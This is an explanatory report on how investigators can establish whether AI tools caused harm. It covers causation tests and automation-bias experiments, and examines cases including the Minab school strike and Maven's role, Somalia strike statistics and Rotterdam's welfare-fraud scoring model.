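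*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) distinguishes such overdetermination from preemption, in which one cause operates and prevents the other from operating. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) illustrates preemption with a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot the victim if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee shoots and kills the victim. Under the but-for test, the trainee's shot made no difference, because the supervisor would have killed the victim anyway.

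NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") is the revised legal test of causation that the ATSB's 2008 report described. The trainee's shot passes the test because it was enough to kill the victim, and nothing else that actually happened was enough. The supervisor never fired, so she did not cause the death. In the benefits case, the flag and the wage rule both pass because each belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to stop the payment.

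The NESS test leaves room for argument about what counts as "sufficient". Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes an account he developed with Judea Pearl that replaces such words with equations. For the stopped payment, let the flag and the rule each be 1 if active and 0 if not, and let

stopped = max(flag, rule).

Switching off the flag doesn't change the payment while the rule is active, but if the rule is switched off, the payment depends only on the flag. Roughly, the account counts a factor as a cause if the harm would depend on it after suitable changes to other factors, so both the flag and the rule count as causes.

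The account can also grade causes by their degree of responsibility, which is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the harm depends on that cause. Here N is 1 for both the flag and the rule, so each scores one-half. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote decided the result, so each voter scores one-sixth. These scores are not probabilities, so a score of one-half does not mean there is a 50% chance that the flag caused the harm.

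Halpern later modified the definition so that other factors can be held only at the values they actually had. Under that version, the flag and the rule are a cause only together. An investigator can avoid the disagreement by reporting that both were active and that either alone would have stopped the payment.

The equations can also be wrong. Two investigators who model the office differently may reach different conclusions, which Halpern considers an advantage because they then have to argue about how the office worked. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) adds that a model can only handle preemption if it includes a variable whose value depends on which cause operated. In a benefits office, that could be a timestamp or a reason code showing whether the flag or the rule stopped the payment first. If the software overwrote that field, investigators can't make up for the missing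 information by choosing a different definition of causation.

### When a person makes the final decision

The same arithmetic works for a decision-support system. The investigator compares how often people decide wrongly after a wrong recommendation with how often they do so in similar cases without one.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2025 with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits (*LLMs in social services*, 2026). The caseworkers answered 45 multiple-choice questions about who qualifies for food stamps. A control group of 31 worked without help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

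The questions were meant to be difficult, and the control group got 49% of them right. On the questions this group found easiest, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by two-thirds. Suppose unaided caseworkers got 75% of the easy questions right. Wrong suggestions would reduce that to 25%, so their error rate would rise from 25% to 75%. RR would be 3, as in the benefits office, and PN would be at least 0.67.

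But caseworkers who saw suggestions made fewer errors overall, with the average error rate falling from 51% to about 30%. An investigator who compared all suggestions with none would therefore get an RR below 1 and a lower limit of zero. A vendor can truthfully say that its tool reduces errors even if the tool caused the error under investigation. To test whether the tool caused that error, the investigator has to separate wrong suggestions from right ones.

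The experiment resembles benefits work more closely than most experiments do, but its caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up, which could have made them rely more on a suggestion than they would in an office with a policy manual.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then showed the cadets advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst and let them change their answers. They compared the cadets with 702 young people of similar education from nine countries. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets changed their answers to match wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

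Those percentages understate the effect of wrong advice, because they include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public would follow wrong advice, based only on trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups. Military training may explain the gap, but so might timing, since the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

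The first answer in this design is close to a direct record of what the person would have decided without the advice, but the experiment does not show how many people would have changed their minds anyway, because those who had no advice could not revise their answers. People who have already committed to an answer may also resist advice more than people who see the advice first. The officer in the housing case saw it first if the claim arrived in a queue for suspension.

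Other studies give different rates. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, but the experiment may have had too few cases to detect a change. Of 13 studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. The evidence was weaker when experts did their usual work than when online workers judged unfamiliar cases.

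The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. An investigator should therefore also check how many clicks, forms or approvals an officer needed to reject a flag.

The choice of comparison can also change what a result means. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly after a correct suggestion and 45.5% after a wrong one. Comparing these figures helps to answer whether a correct suggestion would have prevented an error, but not what the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

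The rates vary so much that an experiment elsewhere cannot supply the missing number for a particular office. The office's own records may supply it if officers entered a provisional decision before seeing the score. If the officer in the housing case had entered "continue payment" and changed it to "suspend" a minute after opening the score, the change would be much stronger evidence about this man's payment than any group rate.

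## Reviewing military strikes when the record is classified

A benefits office makes thousands of similar decisions, so an investigator can compare them. Mistaken air strikes offer few comparable cases. The armed force that carried out a strike also holds most of the records, classifies many of them and usually investigates itself. Three strikes show how much outsiders can learn despite these limits. Only the latest, on a school in Minab, Iran, took place in a campaign known to have used a language model. No public evidence suggests that AI played any part in the other two, in Kabul and in Hawija, Iraq.

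### How the US military reviews civilian deaths

A review can start with a pilot's report, a news story, or a complaint from a relative or a campaign group. The table shows the usual stages.

| Stage | Who does it | What they decide | What outsiders usually receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle damage assessment | The command's analysts; for the last of three phases, usually the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target, then the wider effect | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
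| Civilian harm assessment | The command responsible for the strike | Whether a US strike more likely than not harmed civilians | The date, the place and an estimate of casualties |
| Formal investigation | An officer whom a commander appoints, sometimes from another command | What happened and why | A summary or a redacted copy, often only after a lawsuit |
| Approval and release | The commander who ordered the investigation; in prominent cases, senior Pentagon officials too | Whether to accept the findings and what to declassify | Whatever those officials approve |

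The investigating officer can read the classified records and question the people who planned the strike. But the officer reports to a commander who may share responsibility for the strike and can change or reject the findings. Families may receive a condolence payment, but they have no right to see the file.

Until recently, the Pentagon was strengthening this system. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, describes a Biden-era plan and formal policy to reduce civilian harm, with about 166 new staff. She writes that under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon has since scrapped the policies and eliminated the jobs. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* is less absolute, reporting that Hegseth slashed the size of the main office for civilian protection.

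### Kabul, 29 August 2021

During the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a Kabul courtyard. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Analysts had followed the Toyota for about eight hours and believed its driver was preparing another attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called the strike "righteous", and officials cited a second explosion as a sign that the car had carried a bomb.

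On 10 September Matthieu Aikins and colleagues at The New York Times published a different account. They identified the driver as Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and obtained security camera video of him loading water containers into the car. They found no sign of a second blast. A week later the Pentagon admitted that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

The Air Force's inspector general then reviewed the classified records. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new facts as support for what one already believes). The drone's video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. The inspector general found no violation of law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

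In 2023 Azmat Khan of The New York Times described 66 redacted pages of a military investigation of a strike, which the newspaper had obtained through a lawsuit. Within minutes of the strike, analysts had reported possible civilian deaths, and within three hours they had assessed that at least three children were dead. From the first day, therefore, the military's internal reports were more accurate than its public statements. An investigator should ask for the earliest reports and the times they were made, as well as the final report.

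### Hawija and the missing American intelligence

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a workshop in Hawija where Islamic State made vehicle bombs. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding district, killing at least 70 civilians. Researchers from the peace organisation PAX and Utrecht University later counted 85. The Dutch government did not publicly acknowledge its role until 2019, after journalists revealed it.

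A Dutch commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported in January 2025. It could read classified Dutch records but could not examine the American intelligence behind the target. It was able to establish what Dutch officers had asked before approving the strike, and it criticised them for relying too heavily on the Americans. However, it could not determine how much the Americans had known about the families living nearby. This matters for causation, because a Dutch officer who had asked for more information might have received a warning or nothing useful.

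The commission lacked Dutch evidence as well as an ally's classified information. In March 2025 the Dutch defence ministry disclosed that it had found video of the strike, after telling the commission that the video no longer existed. The ministry had the video all along but had failed to find it, as Tesla had with its crash data.

### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. The school stood inside the walled compound of a Revolutionary Guard base. The site had once been part of the base, but the Iranians had fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade earlier.

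According to the Associated Press, staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. and began calling parents to come and collect their children. State media announced the closure of all schools at 10:15. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing the provincial governor, puts the strike at about 10:45. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. It is unclear how many missiles hit the school.

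Casualty figures differ. The most carefully documented count comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths. It has named 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers died, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. State media have been quoted as reporting both 168 dead in all and 168 children plus 14 adults, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

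Outsiders could not investigate the Minab strike as they had the Kabul strike. Iran shut down the internet, kept most foreign journalists out and used the funerals for propaganda. Families feared punishment for talking to the foreign press.

### How an old database entry became a target

The public explanation of the targeting error comes almost entirely from anonymous officials. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the building had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. That database still listed the building as part of a naval facility. Staff reviewed the site several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

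An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a similar account. One analyst had identified the school as much as seven years earlier, but other agencies and staffs did not learn of it, and the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. The DIA oversees it and is years late in replacing it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised the system's shortcomings in 2020, so at least the general weakness is public. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which may help explain why the entry stayed out of date.

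The newspaper, quoted by Futurism, also cites unnamed sources for a preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, used this outdated DIA data to create the strike's coordinates.

Several later checks could have caught the mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that human reviewers usually look again at a target chosen in advance during the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. New walls and a separate entrance were visible from above. The military can also check the accuracy of the underlying intelligence through an optional procedure called target vetting. Neither Albergotti nor The Decoder could establish whether anyone had used these checks for the school.

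The most damaging allegation comes from CNN. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that senior commanders approved strikes despite database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two unnamed sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If that is right, the people who approved the strike knew the danger of old data, even if they did not know that this building was a school.

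### What Maven and Claude did in the campaign

The US military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir that used Anthropic's language model Claude. In this report's terms, Anthropic was the vendor, Palantir the integrator and the US military the deployer.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how Maven was used in Iran at a Palantir conference in March. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to hit a target and proposed routes and munitions. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

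Accounts of Claude's role are harder to reconcile. The Decoder reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises documents, and that Maven itself can suggest targets and help rank them.

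All three accounts could be accurate. A model might pick out a location from documents, an officer might turn that location into a target with coordinates, and a reporter might call the first step "suggesting" and the second "creating". But none of the accounts shows what Claude did with the Minab compound. Albergotti's sources think the military had probably listed the compound long before the war, in which case no AI system needed to find it.

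### The positions of Palantir, Anthropic and the Pentagon

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, denies that AI picks targets, explaining that targeting is a process (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI.

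If those 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, they averaged four hours of labour per strike. The new figure is about 14 seconds. Planning may not include checking intelligence, which other staff could do separately and more slowly. But Sankar's figures make it more important to find out who did that checking, because a person who spends 14 seconds on a strike cannot also examine the satellite images.

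Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began before the strike and concerned a different use of Claude. Crootof writes that the company told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Maven supports human planners and does not fire weapons itself, so Anthropic's warning does not establish whether Claude was at fault in the Minab strike.

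The Pentagon has not said publicly whether AI played a part. Hegseth's office referred that question to CENTCOM, which declined to comment because of the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Hegseth said that the United States never targets civilians. Unnamed officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame, and that the bombing was ultimately human error regardless of the findings. An investigator reviewing the strike should distrust that conclusion because it does not depend on the evidence.

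Sankar also said that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others, and that users choose which model to run. As with the housing vendor's March model, investigators can do a valid re-run only if someone has kept the version of Claude that Maven used in February, its instructions, and a record of which model each user had selected.

### An investigation that reached CENTCOM in April

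Cohen reports, citing three unnamed sources, that analysts had completed the first two phases of the battle damage assessment within a week of the strike, and that these indicated the United States was responsible. On 11 March, an unnamed official confirmed to NPR that a formal investigation had begun after a preliminary assessment found the US at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). Investigators would interview everyone from the planners to those who fired the missile.

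The Pentagon gave the case to a general from outside CENTCOM. This made the investigator more independent, but CENTCOM still commissioned the inquiry and received the result. Members of Congress say the general submitted a report in April. In May the head of CENTCOM, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). He said the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base.

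Cohen's sources complain that nobody ordered the third phase of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts would have examined all the relevant imagery and intelligence. They say CENTCOM let only a few officers read the interviews, although the interviews could have helped other commanders who were still planning strikes. They suspect a political motive. A year earlier, a DIA assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job.

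Another unnamed official told Cohen that the formal investigation replaced the third phase because the investigators had to be independent of any agency involved in the strike. That reason has some merit, since the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing its own work. But it does not explain why the investigators could not have used a DIA analysis as evidence, or why the report belonged with CENTCOM. The official attributed the delay since April to failures that went back years and needed further examination.

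Members of Congress have pressed for the report in several ways:

- In March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth. TechFinitive's *Is the military's use of AI to blame for civilian casualties* quotes their questions, which include whether the military used Maven to identify the school as a target and whether a human verified it.
- In June senators put a clause in the draft defence bill that would cut off three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget, as Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026) reports. He would have to hand over investigations of several incidents, with "all relevant supporting documents", according to WOKV. Senators of both parties supported the clause.
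- In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version within a week, and for a plan to prevent a repetition.

The demand for supporting documents is the most useful of these for establishing AI's causal role, because a summary could truthfully list old intelligence as a cause and omit Maven. An unclassified version would help the public more. One Democratic senator feared that the administration would classify the findings to avoid admitting responsibility, according to an NBC story that Reader Supported News republished.

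Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American, and later doubted that there could be "a conclusive report". In mid-October, 230 days after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released the investigation. It had admitted its mistake in the Kabul strike after 19 days. IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said senior officials intended to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest.

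### Four explanations of the same strike

Commentators and officials have offered four main explanations, which overlap.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What is missing | Who supplied the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Analysts missed visible changes; commanders ignored warnings about old intelligence | Who saw the warnings, and what they said about this site | Mostly anonymous officials |
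| Bad data | The database listed a naval facility, and the 2019 note was in an unconnected tool | The entry, the note and their dates | Anonymous officials; public criticism of the database since 2020 |
| Overreliance on AI | People often defer to software, and the campaign used Maven heavily | Any sign that someone trusted an AI output about this building | Critics, by inference |
| Speed made possible by AI | Much faster planning; about 1,000 suggested targets on the first day; a reported rush | Whether slower planning would have led to a fresh check | Sankar on planning time; anonymous officials on the rush |

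Bad data is the best-supported explanation. Accounts given to several news organisations agree on it, although the same few officials may have spoken to all of them. The other explanations also involve bad data, since an up-to-date entry would have taken the school off the target list. But someone must have left the entry uncorrected and someone must have relied on it, so "bad data" and "human error" describe different stages of the same failure.

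Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images would have revealed the school. That may be true of a system that had current images and instructions to look for changes, but a model that received only the old database entry would have described the site as a naval facility. His argument supports adding such a check, but it doesn't show what the existing software did.

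Critics' evidence of overreliance comes mainly from earlier cases. Crootof cites the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. In her account, the ship's Aegis combat system labelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it. But the Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. In that respect, the crew should have relied on the software more. Judging whether people trusted a machine too much requires logs and interviews, and neither is public for Minab.

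Speed is a more plausible explanation than overreliance, because CNN's sources say commanders ignored warnings in their hurry. But the military had years to correct the entry, and a slower campaign might have used the same list without rechecking it. A Guard naval base near the Strait of Hormuz might also have been an early target at any pace. To support the speed explanation, an investigator would need to show that planners with less software would have struck fewer places on the first day and used some of the time to vet targets.

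### Applying the four causal questions

| Question | Public answer | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the system used in this case? | Probably for Maven, given its use in almost all strikes; unknown for Claude | Maven's activity log for this target, and the log of requests to Claude |
| What did it output? | Unknown | The saved target file, ranking and document summaries, with any warning about the age of the data |
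| Did anyone act on the output? | Unknown | Times at which each officer opened, changed and approved the file; the investigators' interviews |
| Would the harm have happened without it? | Unknown | Target lists from before the war; vetting records; earlier plans for the opening day |

None of the four questions has a confirmed answer. Even the answer to the first is inferred from the campaign as a whole, and the school strike could be one of the few that Maven did not support.

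The pre-war target lists would be especially valuable. If the building was already on a list, with the same coordinates, before the military began using Maven or Claude, the software did not find it. The investigator could then focus on whether Maven raised its priority or led staff to skip a check. If the building was not on any earlier list, a person or a system added it later, and the investigator should be able to tell which from the activity log.

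The Pentagon could answer much of this without revealing how its sensors work. It could publish the date of the imagery and say whether anyone requested vetting and whether Claude processed any document about the compound. The strike has already happened, so an adversary would learn little from those facts.

### Can a missing warning be a contributing factor?

Suppose the logs show that Maven displayed the old entry exactly as the database supplied it. Palantir could fairly say that the software worked, because nobody had built it to compare the database with other records. Investigators would still have to decide whether the missing comparison contributed to the deaths.

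The NTSB's San Antonio finding is a precedent for saying that a system contributed to an accident even though it worked as designed, since Ford's cruise control was designed in a way that meant it did not respond to the stopped Honda. But almost any accident would have gone differently with some hypothetical safeguard, so an investigator needs a way to limit which missing safeguards to consider.

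The ATSB's 66% threshold can be used to test whether a missing check contributed to a strike. Suppose an automatic comparison with public maps and websites would have had an 80% chance of identifying the school, and reviewers who saw the warning would have removed the target 90% of the time. The comparison would have had a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of preventing the strike, which exceeds the threshold. But if commanders in a hurry would have acted on only 60% of the warnings, the chance falls to 48%, and the missing comparison is not a contributing factor under this test.

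These figures are invented, but they show why CNN's report matters to the case against the software. Commanders who ignored warnings about old data might have ignored another warning. But "this may be a school" is much harder to disregard than a general notice that intelligence is out of date, and military experts told Albergotti that the compound's school would have come off the list if anyone had identified it. An investigator could check how the same commanders responded to specific warnings about other sites.

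The software's role also depends on what officers expected of it. If they had read in Maven's training material that it drew on current intelligence, they had a reason to skip their own check, and the software may have made the strike more likely than a paper list would have. If the screen showed the age of the data and officers knew they had to verify it, the missing comparison was a missed chance to prevent the strike, but the software did not add to the danger.

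Investigators need records from before the war to determine who was responsible for the omission. The contract, the list of required functions and the test reports would show whether the Pentagon asked for a comparison between databases, whether Palantir offered one, and whether anyone rejected it to save money or time. If nobody proposed it, investigators could more accurately name the contributing factor as the Pentagon's decision to speed up targeting without first connecting its databases.

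## Investigating from outside when access is refused

Journalists, researchers and rights groups cannot order anyone to hand over a target file or a model. They can still disprove an official account, as reporters did with security camera video after the Kabul strike, and they can count the dead before a government does. In August 2026 a Pentagon report accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, after strike-by-strike documentation that Airwars describes in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But outside evidence usually shows the harm much better than the software's contribution to it.

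### What each method can answer

| Method | What it can show | Causal question it helps with | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and video | What stood at a site, and when a weapon hit it | Would the harm have happened anyway? (It shows what another check would have revealed) | Whether software played any part |
| Witnesses | From survivors, the harm; from staff, how they worked with the system | Did anyone act on the output? Sometimes the first two questions as well | Whether one person's experience was typical |
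| Procurement records | What a government bought, and which tests the vendor owed it | Was the system used? (Background only) | Whether anyone used it in this case |
| Officials' past statements | Use of a system in a campaign or on a date | Was the system used? (For a group of cases) | Which cases in the group |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Internal reviews, instructions, occasionally code | Any of the four, depending on the document | Whatever the agency blacks out |
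| Statistical comparison | A change in the rate of harm | Would the harm have happened anyway? (For a group) | What else changed at the same time |

Procurement records and information requests work best together. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, asked public agencies about a fraud-detection product called Fraudcaster. Many agencies never replied. Some released their contracts, which required the vendor to supply validation tests. When the group asked for the test results, agencies resisted or said the results were proprietary. The contracts were still useful because an investigator who has one can request a specific document by name. An agency that says it holds no such document then has to explain why the vendor never delivered it.

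Lawsuits can uncover more than information requests, but they are slow. Michigan's unemployment agency launched a fraud-detection system in 2013 that wrongly denied benefits to tens of thousands of people. Ten years later, most of what the claimants' lawyers knew about its design came from litigation, and one of them told Feathers he still wasn't sure he had seen the actual algorithm.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

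On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Project Maven had helped find the targets: "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." Maven began as a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to recognise vehicles, buildings and people in images, and Palantir's Maven Smart System now displays its results.

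In 2025 the Pentagon acknowledged that the strikes had killed one civilian and said it had contacted the family. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identifies him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His brother said the strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. The Pentagon's condolence letter to the family, dated 29 January 2025, did not describe the strike.

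The letter is strong evidence that al-Rawi was the civilian whose death the Pentagon had acknowledged. The evidence that AI helped select the car is weaker, because Moore was speaking about the whole night and may have meant that computer vision helped with only some of the targets.

CENTCOM told Airwars that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point", but also that it had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. Both statements could be true if nobody checked whether AI was used. That is quite likely, because Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and says that none so far has examined the technology behind the choice of target. If nobody checked, the investigation's finding does little to rule out the use of AI.

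The second answer suggests that the military either did not record which intelligence supported the target or did not check. It may be easier to establish whether AI contributed to later strikes. By 2025 the intelligence agency that runs Maven's image-recognition software used AI routinely enough to have created a standard label for intelligence products made with it. If target files keep those labels, a reviewer can check for them there.

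Even proof that Maven found the car would not show that Maven made a mistake. The planners may have wanted to hit that car, and software can correctly recognise a vehicle without showing who will be standing beside it. An investigator would need to know who checked for bystanders shortly before the launch, and what they could see.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, tried to get around the missing records by comparing many strikes. The study appeared on 18 November 2026 on Airwars' site and in The Intercept. It divides the strikes at December 2017, when, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces. The number of strikes in which the software was used is not public.

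Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the study's figures. The deaths per strike and the last column are derived from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
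| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times |

Most of the additional deaths came from the additional strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher death toll per strike or better reporting of deaths.

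Chance could explain the rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from one in seven (about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes) to one in five (about 31 of the 153 later ones). The 95% Wilson intervals for those shares, about 8% to 25% and about 15% to 27%, overlap heavily.

The study lists several rival explanations. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, officers had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

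The looser rules date from March 2017, so they were in force for about eight months of the "before" period. The Intercept's *U.S. Air Strikes in Somalia Kill Civilians in Wave of Attacks* (2019) describes Amnesty International's finding that a strike on 12 November 2017 killed three civilian men who had gone to irrigate farmland. Amnesty linked such incidents to the broader mandate, and this one happened before Maven's reported arrival. It would be more informative to split the data into three periods: before the looser rules, under them but before Maven, and after Maven's arrival. If the rate of harm jumped in spring 2017 and then stayed level, the rules would be the better explanation, while a jump only after December would make Maven a more plausible cause.

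The military's own explanation is public for one drone strike in the later period, which killed a woman and her young daughter on 1 April 2018. According to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a secret military investigation blamed faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a team whose members considered themselves inexperienced. The investigation cleared the team of breaking the rules of engagement. Inexperience and haste could have raised the death toll with or without new software.

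The counts are uncertain too. Airwars combines local and international news, military statements, social media and documents from information requests, and it took much of its pre-2019 data from another organisation. If reporting improved, harm would seem to rise. *Back Again* (2023), an analysis of Airwars' records, counts 329 likely US strikes on al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda. The US military's Africa Command had claimed 245 of them.

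Using official figures instead would not solve the problem. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while the military had confirmed five. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document showing that Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in 2018 and judged two credible. The document and a former commander's remarks suggest that the command may have counted every man of military age as a combatant.

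### "No evidence of reduced harm" and "AI increased harm"

People who promote Maven have argued that it would spare civilians. An excerpt from Manson's book in Breaking Defense (2026) describes how the Marine colonel behind the project wanted US forces to kill fewer civilians by mistake. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians.

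The Somalia figures provide no evidence of this benefit, because every measure in the table got worse after Maven arrived. But they can't establish whether AI increased harm, because they don't show what would have happened without Maven. If looser rules alone would have raised the share of strikes that harmed civilians to 30%, the observed share of about 20% would mean Maven had helped. If the rules alone would have raised it to 15%, Maven may have made things worse.

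For the same reason, they cannot prove that Maven failed to protect anyone. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is correct about the timing, but many readers will take it to mean that AI caused the rise. The article says the cause is "nigh impossible" to establish from so few known cases.

It is also unclear how much the military used Maven in Somalia in those two years. Airwars' own report on al-Rawi dates Maven's first major deployment to 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Both dates can be right if the work in Somalia was a small trial, but in that case most of the 153 strikes may not have involved Maven. Manson reports that early Maven models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, but the models may have done better in Somalia because engineers had first trained them on drone footage from there.

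Anyone repeating the study would have less official information. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that Africa Command still announces strikes but in 2025 stopped sharing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

In March 2023 Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, and WIRED published an analysis of a machine-learning model that Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for investigation. The consultancy Accenture had helped build the model. The reporters had sent information requests to governments across Europe, and only Rotterdam handed over its trained model, after a year of negotiation. This gave them white-box access, which outsiders almost never get.

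Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters looked at the charts' source code and found the individual records behind them, which did not include names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said that this "should not have happened" and asked them to delete the records. Lighthouse consulted privacy experts and lawyers, then decided to keep the records for the analysis and delete them after publication.

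The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each containing up to nine questions and built to correct the errors of the trees before it, to produce a score from 0 to 1. The city ranked about 30,000 recipients by score and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of those with the highest scores.

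To test one variable, the reporters made two copies of the whole dataset and changed only that variable. For gender, they listed everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, then ran the model on both. This counterfactual re-run covered thousands of records at once. They counted a score as high if it fell in the top tenth of scores in the original data.

Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high score, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When the reporters changed several variables together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high score as a single Dutch man.

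The method also showed which differences came from other variables. In the original data, parents were over-represented among high scores by a factor of almost 1.7. When the reporters set the number of children to one for everyone and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. So most of the difference came from other traits that parents tend to share, such as a past relationship.

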